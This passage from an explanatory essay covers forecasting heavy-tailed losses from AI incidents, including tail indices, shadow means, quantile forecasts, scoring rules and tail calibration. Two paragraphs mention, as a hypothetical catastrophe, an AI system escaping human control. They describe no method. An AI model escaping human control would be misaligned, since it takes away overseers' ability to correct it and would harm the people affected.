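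Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to such a model and fitted it to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Roodman (2026), a later version, gives 2047 as the median year of the explosion and describes an explosion as all but inevitable. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, where only about a fifth would fall if the predicted distributions were right. The model may therefore overstate the randomness of growth, or the early figures, which historians had to reconstruct, may be too smooth.

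Researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that output explodes in finite time in an economy where production creates data that allow more automation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI that speeds up AI research and derives a probability distribution for the date of the explosion.

In any of these models, if there is some chance of an explosion before a given date, expected output on that date is infinite. Expected output can be infinite even if we exclude cases where the explosion has already happened. In the equation above, output exceeds a large value y only during the last y^(−ε)/(εc) years before T. If T is uncertain, the chance that a given date falls in that window is proportional to y^(−ε), so output on that date has a power-law tail with index ε. Its mean is infinite if ε is 1 or below.

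For example, suppose that ε = 1 and the economy now grows by 3% a year. Output then exceeds 1,000 times its present level only in the last 12 days before the explosion. If there is a 2% chance of an explosion in the year after some future date, there is about a 1 in 1,500 chance that output on that date is more than 1,000 times today's. Each doubling of the threshold halves this probability, so each doubling adds the same amount to expected output, about 46% of today's output. Expected output therefore depends on how high output can go.

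Few economists think that output can become infinite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls a strict singularity physically impossible but a strong acceleration of growth possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the explosion date as the latest time by which something outside the model must take over. Roodman found that adding natural resources to his model removes the infinities and can turn an explosion into a collapse. These models are evidence that the range of future output is very wide, but they give no tail index that a forecaster could estimate from data.

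### The finite-world objection

The same objection applies to losses, since the world has finite wealth and a finite number of people. No loss can be infinite, so the true variance of losses must be finite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can ever be sure that real data come from a model with an infinite mean. In practice, what matters is whether the limit on losses is low enough to affect the data a forecaster will see.

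If no incident in the running example with α = 1.5 can cost more than $1 trillion, the variance is finite. M is then a million times the minimum loss, and the cutoff formula from the first section gives an average square of 3 × (1,000 − 1), or about 3,000. The standard deviation is about $55 million, and the mean barely changes from $3 million.

Without the ceiling, only one incident in a billion would have cost more than $1 trillion, so a realistic sample looks the same with or without it. The standard deviation is about $6 million in a typical record of 1,000 incidents and about $22 million in a typical record of a million. The sample standard deviation keeps growing with more data and approaches $55 million only at around a billion incidents.

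The true standard deviation also depends on the largest possible loss, which nobody knows precisely. If it were $500 trillion, roughly the world's total wealth, the standard deviation would be about $260 million instead of $55 million. Chen and Wang give a similar reason for keeping models with infinite moments. They argue that such models often fit the data better, and that capping the loss or attaching a thinner tail can produce results that are misleading or that depend on the correction chosen. Contracts and company assets can cap what one party pays at a much lower amount.

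Some AI risks may include a small separate chance of a disaster that destroys most of what could be lost, such as an AI system escaping human control. Losses at or near the ceiling could then be far more common than a power law fitted to ordinary incidents suggests. If each incident had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, that chance would be a thousand times what the power law implies, and it would raise the standard deviation from $55 million to about $1 billion.

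### The shadow mean

When α is below 1, the ceiling determines the mean as well as the variance. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, developed a way to estimate the mean in this case. They start from an outcome Y that lies between a lower bound L and a known upper bound H, and transform it into

Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

Z is almost the same as Y when Y is far below the ceiling H, differing by about half a percent when Y is 1% of H. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. Z therefore has no ceiling, so the analyst can fit an ordinary heavy tail to it with the peaks-over-threshold method. Reversing the transformation gives the distribution of Y, including the part between the largest observation and the ceiling. The mean of that distribution is the shadow mean.

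If cyber losses are at least $1 million, have a tail index of 0.7 (the top of the published range) and cannot exceed $1 trillion, the shadow mean is about $186 million per incident. The average in a typical record of 1,000 incidents is about $82 million, less than half the shadow mean. The largest loss in such a record is typically about $33 billion, and nearly three-quarters of the shadow mean comes from losses larger than that. Raising the ceiling to $10 trillion doubles the shadow mean to about $370 million but would almost never change the record.

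Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the method to deaths in war, with the world's population as the ceiling, and calculated the mean for conflicts above various sizes. The shadow mean reached almost three times the sample mean. With past deaths rescaled to today's population, the ratio was between 1.6 and 7.5. Their *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) did the same for pandemics, whose death tolls also appear to have an infinite mean.

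A shadow mean is only as reliable as the estimated tail and the chosen ceiling. With α = 0.8 instead of 0.7, the shadow mean in the cyber example would fall from $186 million to about $69 million. Still, the sample average is worse when α is below 1, because it leaves out losses larger than any yet recorded. For most AI harms, forecasters don't yet have the loss records needed to calculate either figure.

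## What a forecast should state

Few AI harms have a loss record long enough to give a reliable average. Whatever the tail index, a forecaster can state quantiles, the probability of exceeding each of several thresholds, and an estimate of the tail index with a range. The usual form, a mean plus or minus a standard deviation, fails when the variance is infinite and misleads when it is finite but the tail is heavy.

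### One forecast in two forms

Suppose a forecaster has a record of 1,000 incidents from the running example with α = 1.5, but doesn't know the true distribution. The average loss in the record is about $3 million, and the standard deviation is typically about $6 million. The usual forecast for the next incident would be "$3 million, plus or minus $6 million". Read as a normal distribution, this gives a 95% range from −$9 million to $15 million, though no incident costs less than $1 million. It also makes a loss of $100 million or more practically impossible, because $100 million is 16 standard deviations above the mean, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000.

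The other form starts from quantiles. Half of the incidents cost less than $1.6 million and 90% cost less than $4.6 million. The 100 incidents above $4.6 million give a Hill estimate of, say, 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.8. Extending a power law from $4.6 million puts the 99% quantile at about $22 million, or between $17 million and $32 million across that interval. It also gives these exceedance probabilities:

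| Threshold | Chance that an incident exceeds it | Range for α from 1.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1 in 32 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 25 |
| $100m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 400 |
| $1bn | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 6,300 |

The range spans a factor of 1.6 at $10 million and a factor of 25 at $1 billion, which shows how little we can learn from the record about billion-dollar losses. Both ranges assume a power law, so a complete forecast also gives the estimate from the lognormal that resembles this distribution between its 90% and 99% quantiles. Under that lognormal, the chance of a $1 billion loss is about 1 in 2.5 million.

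These statements stay reliable because none of them requires averaging the losses. In a record of 1,000 incidents, the standard error of the share above $10 million is about 0.6 percentage points, whether the largest loss was $50 million or $50 billion. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue more generally that a quantity's tail properties can be stable even when its averages are useless. They trust the tail index more than observed frequencies, which give no information about losses larger than any on record.

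### When the user wants one number

Many research groups published single predicted death tolls for COVID-19. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo object to such forecasts because the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity is far from almost every outcome. In their illustrative lognormal distribution, 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. In the running example with α = 1.5, 81% of incidents cost less than the mean.

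They advise treating any quantity with a tail index of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice, because its sample average converges too slowly. Cirillo repeats the advice in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field. The advice applies to averages, though, and the median of the running example is easy to estimate at any tail index.

The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that "point forecasts are close to useless" but added that forecasting whole distributions is really hard. Many users can also use only one figure. A finance director, for example, can't enter a distribution in a budget line. The best figure for such a user depends on the consequences of the errors.

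If missing by a dollar costs the same in either direction, the best single number is the median, $1.59 million. More often a shortfall costs more than an excess. Suppose a company sets aside a reserve r for an incident, and each unused dollar costs it c while each missing dollar costs it s. One more dollar in the reserve is wasteful if the loss turns out below r and useful if it turns out above. The two effects balance when

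P(X > r) = c / (c + s).

If a missing dollar costs nine times as much as an unused one, the right reserve is the 90% quantile, $4.6 million. If it costs 99 times as much, the right reserve is the 99% quantile, about $22 million. The rule uses only probabilities, so it works even when the mean is infinite.

An insurer that pays thousands of such losses in full needs the mean, and no quantile can replace it. The range around the mean should reflect the uncertainty in α. For the forecast above, α between 1.8 and 1.2 gives a mean between $2.7 million and $4.4 million. A forecaster should also state which statistic a number represents, since "$3 million" is too high for a median and far too low for a prudent reserve.

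### The dispute over yes/no questions

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask yes/no questions, such as whether a government will fall by a given date, rather than how large an outcome will be. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used them to identify "superforecasters", people whose probabilities were unusually accurate year after year. Nassim Taleb argues that this skill does not carry over to outcomes whose harm depends on their size.

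In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the event. They wrote that most real exposures are vanilla and that binaries capture them poorly.

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the argument a mathematical form. Let P(X > K) be the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold K. People often estimate the expected loss from such events as K · P(X > K), which assumes that each one causes a loss of exactly K. For a power-law tail with α above 1, the true expected loss is α/(α−1) times that estimate. This factor is 1.67 at α = 2.5, 3 at α = 1.5 and 11 at α = 1.1. For a normal distribution, the factor approaches 1 as K rises, and is already 1.06 at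 a threshold that one outcome in 10,000 exceeds.

A change in the distribution can lower the probability of a large loss while raising the expected loss from such events. If the standard deviation of a lognormal loss's logarithm rises from 1 to 2 and its mean stays fixed, the chance of a loss above the mean falls from 31% to 16%, but the share of the expected loss that comes from such losses rises from 69% to 84%. Someone who tracked only the probability would conclude that the risk had halved, even though these losses now account for more of the expected loss.

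Taleb gives the example of Morgan Stanley, a bank that in 2007 tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices. Its position gained from a mild decline but lost heavily in a severe one. A correct yes/no forecast of a decline did not protect the bank, because its result depended on how far prices fell.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that people can both improve their probability estimates and prepare for extremes. Their forecasting programme aimed to help intelligence analysts, so the organisers picked questions that could be settled soon and whose answers seemed between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's squared forecasting errors were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

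They also argue that Taleb's own advice relies on probabilities. He recommends precaution only against genuine systemic risks, so somebody has to judge which alarming stories are too improbable to act on. Better forecasting reduces false alarms. On their illustrative curves, a policy that catches 84% of real threats raises false alarms in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and in 67% with ordinary forecasters.

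However, Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and acknowledge that nobody knows at what point it disappears. For extreme risks, they would ask forecasters for full probability distributions instead of yes/no answers, and score them with a heavy penalty for missing rare events.

Tetlock and colleagues asked what a US president would have done in 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) were not persuaded, and asked in *The Probability Conflation* what a commander would do differently on learning that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea was 17% and not 15%. The examples are compatible because, for a given size of harm, the rise from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected loss by ten, while the rise from 15% to 17% adds 13%. The usefulness of a better probability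 depends on how large the correction is, and Taleb is right that correcting the assumed size of the harm can matter more.

### A ladder of thresholds

A forecaster can ask several yes/no questions about the same loss, for example whether it will exceed $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Taleb notes that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take infinitely many such bets. The running example shows how much a finite set of questions misses. With a minimum loss of $1 million, incidents above $K million account for a share K^(1−α) of the expected loss when α is above 1. The last column uses the cyber-loss example from the previous section, with α = 0.7 and a loss ceiling of $1 trillion.

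| Top rung of the ladder | Expected loss beyond it, α = 2.5 | α = 1.5 | α = 0.7, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 3.2% | 32% | 99% |
| $100m | 0.1% | 10% | 96% |
| $1bn | 0.003% | 3.2% | 91% |

The probability of a loss above $10 million is, on its own, a poor guide to expected loss when the tail index α is 1.5. Multiplying the threshold by its probability gives $0.32 million per incident, but incidents above $10 million contribute $0.95 million. If the forecast adds two higher thresholds, up to $1 billion, only 3.2% of the expected loss lies above the highest one, so a set of thresholds can still work when variance is infinite. This approach fails when the tail index is below 1, because nearly all the expected loss then lies above $1 billion. Published estimates of the tail index for cyber losses are below 1.

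The rungs also need to be close together. A loss between $10 million and $100 million could be near either end, so rungs ten times apart determine the expected loss below the top rung only to within a factor of ten. Ten questions, each at double the previous threshold, would run from $2 million to about $1 billion and narrow that to a factor of two. Alternatively, the forecaster can assume a power law between rungs and calculate its index, α. If the chances of exceeding $10 million and $100 million are 3.16% and 0.1%, their ratio is 31.6, and α is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, or 1.5.

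Tetlock and colleagues concede that superforecasters have not proved themselves on very small probabilities. The chances per incident for the rare rungs are 3%, 0.1% and 0.003%, all far outside the tested range. Asking about a year instead of an incident helps. If 1,000 incidents happen each year, the chance that at least one costs more than $100 million is 63% with α = 1.5 and 1% with α = 2.5. That question falls within the tested range if the tail is heavy, and the outcome helps to show which α is right. With α = 1.5, the chance of at least one incident above $1 billion is 3% in one year and 27% over ten years, but the ten-year forecast takes ten years to check.

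Taleb, Richman and colleagues also warn about thresholds that no loss has yet crossed. They treat the exceedance probability itself as uncertain, with a beta distribution, and calculate the corresponding loss. That loss has a power-law tail with index aα, where a is the beta distribution's first parameter and α is the assumed tail index. A forecaster who starts with no opinion has a = 1, and each observed loss above the threshold adds 1. With α = 1.5 and no such losses, the index is 1.5, so the implied loss has infinite variance. After ten such losses, the index is 16.5 and the variance is finite. A ladder is therefore most reliable at its lower thresholds, and its estimates above the largest recorded loss depend on the assumed tail index.

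For the most extreme AI risks, there may be no data to extrapolate from. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts them with asteroid strikes, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. In a 2022 tournament discussed in the essay, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. Losses from past AI incidents give little help in choosing between these estimates, because an AI system escaping human control is a different kind of event from a chatbot malfunctioning. A forecaster who includes such an outcome should say that its probability is a judgement and explain the reasons for it.

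### Dates that may never arrive

Forecasts of when something will happen can have an infinite mean for a different reason. If there is any chance that an event never happens, its expected date is infinite, because the average includes that chance multiplied by an infinite wait. Replacing "never" with a distant date doesn't help. If the chance of never is 10%, substituting a date a billion years away puts the expected date at least 100 million years away.

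If an event has probability q of never happening, every quantile below 1 − q is a finite date, so the median is a finite date whenever q is below 50%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. The table below uses 2047 as the median and adds invented probabilities that this never happens. It assumes that, if the milestone does come, it has the same chance of arriving each year from 2026 onward, given that it has not already arrived.

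| Chance of never | Median | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | Expected date | Expected date if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2047 | 2068 | 2096 | 2056 | 2056 |
| 10% | 2047 | 2072 | none | infinite | 2052 |
| 30% | 2047 | none | none | infinite | 2043 |

The dates in the last column get earlier as "never" becomes more likely, because holding the median at 2047 forces the remaining probability into earlier years. A forecaster who published only the expected date if the milestone happens would seem to be growing more confident while becoming more doubtful that it will happen at all.

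Survey analysts can make a similar error by discarding "never" answers. If 20 of 100 respondents say "never" and the analyst drops them, the median becomes about the 40th earliest answer instead of the 50th. Counting "never" as later than any date avoids this, because the median depends only on the order of the answers.

Asking for a probability by a fixed date avoids the difficulty. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked how likely a "rapid" scenario was, in which AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the general public 18.1%. Respondents didn't have to estimate what would happen after 2030 or whether the milestone would ever come. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that used the same format for machine intelligence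 far beyond human ability. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that it would arrive within 30 years after human-level machines, leaving 25% for later or never.

The wording of the question still matters. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, which is not quite the same as asking what will happen. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of a related expert panel, needed correcting after a reader traced a reporting error to a question that asked people to predict others' judgements.

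### What medians leave out

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. After seeing historical data, respondents gave a median forecast for each economic outcome, both overall and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. For some outcomes, such as economic growth, they also gave 10% and 90% quantiles for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. For others, such as productivity growth, they gave only medians, so the survey doesn't show how uncertain they were about those outcomes.

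A median forecast can stay the same however bad the worst outcomes are. Economists' median forecast was that US output would grow by 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050, close to the recent 2.4%. In the rapid scenario, their median for 2050 was 3.5%, but their typical 10% and 90% quantiles were 1% and 7%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some economists also mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk in their written reasons.

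Medians also hide individuals who disagree strongly. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), one of the superforecasters reports answering an equivalent question in a separate survey with 32% annual growth from 2030 to 2050, and a range of 11% to 85%. At 32%, output would grow about 260-fold in 20 years, compared with 1.6-fold at 2.5%. If the other 37 superforecasters all expected 2.5%, the median would still be 1.6-fold, but the average would be 8.4-fold, and one person's answer would account for 81% of the total. The outlier may be wrong, but readers need to know about the answer because it matters for any decision that depends on expected output. How much weight to give it is a question about combining forecasts.

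A forecast that stops at the 90% quantile doesn't describe the worst tenth of outcomes. In the running example with α = 1.5, that tenth accounts for 46% of the expected loss. For growth forecasts, Karger and colleagues filled this gap by fitting a normal curve to each person's quantiles and capping the tails of the combined distribution at 0% and 10% growth. They chose these methods to study disagreement, for which the far tail matters less, but some experts had forecast growth well above 10%.

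The published quantiles fit both a normal curve and a curve with an exponential tail, but the two give very different chances of extreme growth. A normal curve with a median of 3.5% and a 90% quantile of 7% puts the chance of growth above 15% at about 1 in 80,000. An exponential tail through the same two points puts it at about 1 in 400. As Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo point out, an exponentially distributed growth rate produces a power law in the quantity that grows. If the economy grew at the same rate for 25 years, the exponential tail would give its final output a tail index of about 1.8 and an infinite variance. The normal curve would make output lognormal, with a finite variance.

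The survey could have narrowed this gap by asking respondents for their probabilities that growth would exceed 10%, 20% and 30% a year. Some researchers have discussed AI raising growth to around 30%, far above any group's median in the survey. Economists who agreed on a 3.5% median might have given very different probabilities for these thresholds.

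## Checking calibration and comparing forecasters

Once the outcomes are known, an evaluator can check calibration by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happened, and can rank forecasters by scoring each forecast and comparing the averages. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Someone who forecasts the distribution of all past losses for every new incident will be calibrated as long as that distribution stays the same, but a forecaster who knows which company an attacker has broken into should score better. Heavy tails have little effect on the usual calibration checks but make the usual rankings much less reliable.

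### Calibration checks that work for any tail

The simplest check is interval coverage. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are right, about 90% of outcomes fall inside them. A second check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the forecast gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. For the running example's Pareto forecast (α = 1.5), the PIT value is 0.968 for a $10 million loss and 0.999999 for a $10 billion loss. Calibrated forecasts produce PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

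Both checks use only the outcome's position within the forecast distribution, so neither requires a finite variance or even a finite mean. If a $10 million loss and a $10 billion loss both exceed the forecast's 90th percentile, each adds one count to the top bar of a ten-bar histogram.

Quantile checks provide little information about the largest 1% of losses. If a forecaster's 99% quantiles are exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 cases will have a loss above them. If losses exceed a stated quantile twice as often as they should, an evaluator needs roughly 75 cases at the 90% quantile, but about 900 at the 99% quantile, for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the 5% significance level.

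For most AI harms, there are too few cases to check forecasts further out in the tail. If losses follow the Pareto distribution but a forecaster uses the lognormal that matches it at the 90% and 99% quantiles, the forecaster will estimate that one incident in 10,000 exceeds $167 million. The true rate is about one in 2,200, and an evaluator would need more than 10,000 cases to detect the error.

A histogram can also be flat because errors cancel out. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who knows the true distribution for each case but forecasts an equal mixture of it and a copy shifted one unit up or down, with a coin toss deciding the direction. Every forecast is biased, but the PIT values are exactly uniform.

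### What each score requires

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and an outcome. When lower scores are better, a rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting what they believe. The common scores work as follows, where y is the outcome.

- Squared error is (x − y)² for a point forecast x. The best report is the mean.
- Absolute error is |x − y|, and the best report is the median.
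- Quantile loss, for a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, is τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.
- The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of an event and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the integral of the Brier score over every possible threshold, ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is no larger than z and 0 otherwise.
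- The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density.

Heavy tails affect these scores very differently. For each score, the table gives the tail index the outcomes must have for the expected score to be finite, and the tail index they must have for an ordinary error bar around one forecaster's average score to be valid.

| Score | Finite expected score | Valid error bars |
|---|---|---|
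| Squared error | α above 2 | α above 4 |
| Absolute error, quantile loss, CRPS | α above 1 | α above 2 |
| Brier score | any α | any α |
| Logarithmic score, power-law forecast | any α | any α |
| Logarithmic score, normal forecast | α above 2 | α above 4 |

The last two rows differ because the logarithm of a Pareto density falls in proportion to ln y, which has finite moments of every order. The logarithm of a normal density falls in proportion to y², so the score again depends on squared error.

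### One surprise, six scores

Suppose an incident costs $1 billion, and three forecasters each gave a distribution in advance. One used the correct Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, one used α = 2.5, and one used a normal distribution with a mean of $3 million and a standard deviation of $6 million. The second column gives the correct forecast's score on an ordinary $2 million incident. Losses are in millions of dollars.

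| Score | $2m loss, α = 1.5 | $1bn loss, α = 1.5 | $1bn loss, α = 2.5 | $1bn loss, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 1 | 994,009 | 996,669 | 994,009 |
| Absolute error of the median | 0.41 | 998.4 | 998.7 | 997.0 |
| Quantile loss at 99% | 0.20 | 968.7 | 983.8 | 973.2 |
| CRPS | 0.33 | 995.6 | 997.9 | 993.6 |
| Brier score for "above $100m" | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.99998 | 1 |
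| Logarithmic score | 1.3 | 16.9 | 23.3 | 13,808 |

On this outcome, absolute error and CRPS both rank the normal forecast above the correct one, because they measure distance in dollars and the normal forecast happens to have more of its probability at $5 to $10 million. All three forecasts were off by nearly a billion dollars, so the differences between their scores are tiny relative to the scores.

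Only the logarithmic score clearly separates the three. But it gives an infinite penalty to any forecast that assigned the outcome zero density, regardless of its record on other incidents. A hard loss ceiling is therefore safe only if losses can't exceed it.

The Brier score is stable because it can't exceed 1, but it hardly distinguishes a stated chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. If α = 1.5 is right, it takes about 16,000 incidents for the Brier score at the $100 million threshold to put that forecast two standard errors ahead of α = 2.5, compared with about 73 for the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score has this advantage because it uses the size of every loss, and the advantage would shrink if the two forecasts agreed on ordinary losses and differed only in the tail.

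### Comparing differences instead of averages

A forecaster's average score can be very unstable even when the difference between two forecasters' scores is not. In the running example, the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 1.5, and the forecast with α = 2.5 has an expected CRPS of 1.58. In a record of 1,000 incidents, a single $1 billion loss adds about 1.0 to both averages but changes the gap between them by only 0.002. If the evaluator had scored the two forecasters on different incidents, the loss would have raised only one average, by much more than the expected gap of 0.08. For fixed forecasts with finite means, the difference in CRPS is bounded, however large the loss.

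Squared error lacks this protection. The difference between the squared errors of two fixed forecasts x₁ and x₂ is (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 2y), which grows with the outcome y and so has the same tail index as the losses. Averaged over a record, this difference depends on the data only through the sample mean, so the forecast closer to the sample mean scores better. With α = 1.5, the sample mean is below the true mean about two times in three, so a forecast slightly below the true mean will usually score better than the true mean.

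When α is 1 or below, as some estimates suggest for cyber losses, the expected CRPS is infinite too. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger give the conditions for the energy score, a generalisation of CRPS that raises every distance to a power β. The expected score is finite if β is below α, and ordinary error bars work if β is below α/2. For α = 0.7, β = 0.3 meets both conditions. Another option is to apply CRPS to the logarithm of the loss, which is equivalent to weighting each threshold z by 1/z. The $1 billion surprise then gives the correct forecast a penalty of 5.9 and the forecast with α = 2.5 a penalty of 6.3. This score treats a tenfold error the same way at any loss size, so it is better suited to testing whether a forecaster understands the tail than to measuring errors in dollars.

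### Why no score can certify a tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that if an evaluator asks forecasters for a tail index and scores their answers directly, no score makes the true index the unique best report.

Suppose a scoring rule always gave the true tail index a strictly better expected score than any other report. Mix a distribution with α = 1.5 and one with α = 2.5, drawing from the first with probability λ. For any λ above zero, the mixture's tail index is 1.5, because the heavier tail dominates far enough out. When λ is close to 0, nearly all outcomes come from the lighter-tailed distribution, so a report of 2.5 must have the better expected score, while a report of 1.5 must do better when λ is close to 1. The gap between the two expected scores is linear in λ, so it is zero at some λ in between. This contradicts the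 assumption, because the mixture's tail index is still 1.5 there and a report of 1.5 should have the strictly better expected score.

Asking forecasters for whole distributions doesn't remove the difficulty. If the true distribution is the Pareto with α = 2.5, its expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which has the same unit as the losses, is about $417,000. A forecaster who mixes in 1% of the Pareto with α = 1.5 predicts an infinite variance and eleven times the true chance of a loss above $1 billion, but this raises the expected CRPS by only about $8 per incident. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that under every proper scoring rule, a small enough admixture makes the expected penalty as close to zero as one likes. Allen and colleagues extended the result to evaluators who use several scores at once.

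Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, think the result matters less in practice than it seems to. The same mixture would make it impossible to score a forecast of the variance, yet nobody stops scoring ordinary forecasts for that reason. No method can detect a component of a mixture so rare that the sample probably contains no observations from it. They argue that expected scores work the same way for predicting yearly maxima, or the sizes of losses above a threshold, as they do elsewhere.

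An evaluator can use a score to compare how well forecasts did at the sizes that occurred, but not to show that a forecast has the right tail index. The reason is much the same as the one behind Bahadur and Savage's theorem, which rules out an assumption-free test of the mean. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

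### Judging only the disasters

People often examine forecasts only after something terrible has happened. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six seismologists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a statistical problem. If evaluators look only at cases where a catastrophe occurred, always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy.

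The simulation has 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know (variance 1/3) and a part that nobody could know (variance 2/3). The perfect forecaster reports the knowable part. The "extremist" adds 2.5 to that number, a deliberate and absurd bias.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
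| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores best on the largest outcomes. The outcomes here had normal tails, so the problem doesn't depend on infinite variance, though heavy tails make it more tempting to look only at the extremes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that sorting forecasts by what happened is enough to introduce the bias, while sorting them by what the forecaster said does not. An evaluator can safely check how often disasters followed forecasts of at least 10%, but checking how high the forecasts were before the disasters would bias the evaluation.

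After a large AI incident, journalists will look for the people who predicted it. Some of them will have predicted one every year.

Evaluators can still emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration by restricting the CRPS integral to thresholds above some level u. This keeps the score proper, whereas multiplying it by a weight that depends on the outcome does not. *Beyond the record* (2026) uses the restricted score for weather forecasts, with previous records as the values of u. The restricted score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising all forecast values and outcomes below u to u, so false alarms count as well as missed records.

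Exaggerating losses worsens a forecaster's average score. Suppose u = $10 million and an alarmist forecasts every loss at ten times its true scale. On each incident that costs less than $10 million, the alarmist scores 5.0 and an honest forecaster scores 0.005, where lower is better. The alarmist does better by 30 points on a $1 billion loss, but only one incident in 32,000 is that large.

### Checks aimed at the tail

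Allen and colleagues propose a form of calibration for extremes. The evaluator picks a high threshold t and checks two things. The first is occurrence, meaning that the number of outcomes above t should match the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. The second is severity. For each outcome above t, the evaluator computes

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the PIT value given that the outcome exceeded t, and these values should again be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold more and more closely as t rises.

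In the running example, a forecaster who used α = 2.5 would expect about 3 losses above $10 million among 1,000 incidents. If α is really 1.5, there will be about 32, so the occurrence ratio will be about 10. The severity forecast would also be wrong, giving a $50 million loss a value of 0.98 instead of 0.91.

Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration, and the difference mattered when Allen and colleagues compared 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts at 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. Two of their methods corrected the raw forecasts by fitting a distribution, one with a light-tailed logistic shape and the other with a generalised extreme value (GEV) shape, which allows a heavy tail. The logistic forecasts had a slightly better average CRPS, by about 1%, but they understated heavy rain. They were badly miscalibrated above 10 mm and 15 mm, where the GEV forecasts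 were much more reliable.

The GEV forecasts showed some evidence of miscalibration, with p-values of 0.01 for severity at 10 mm and 0.04 for occurrence at 15 mm. The tests treat all cases as independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to several stations on the same day, so the p-values overstate the evidence against any of the methods. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies the same two checks to AI models that forecast record heat.

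Checking tail calibration requires outcomes above the threshold. In the rainfall data, the 15 mm threshold was roughly the 99.5% quantile, and about 400 cases exceeded it. In a list of 1,000 AI incidents, about 5 would exceed the same quantile.

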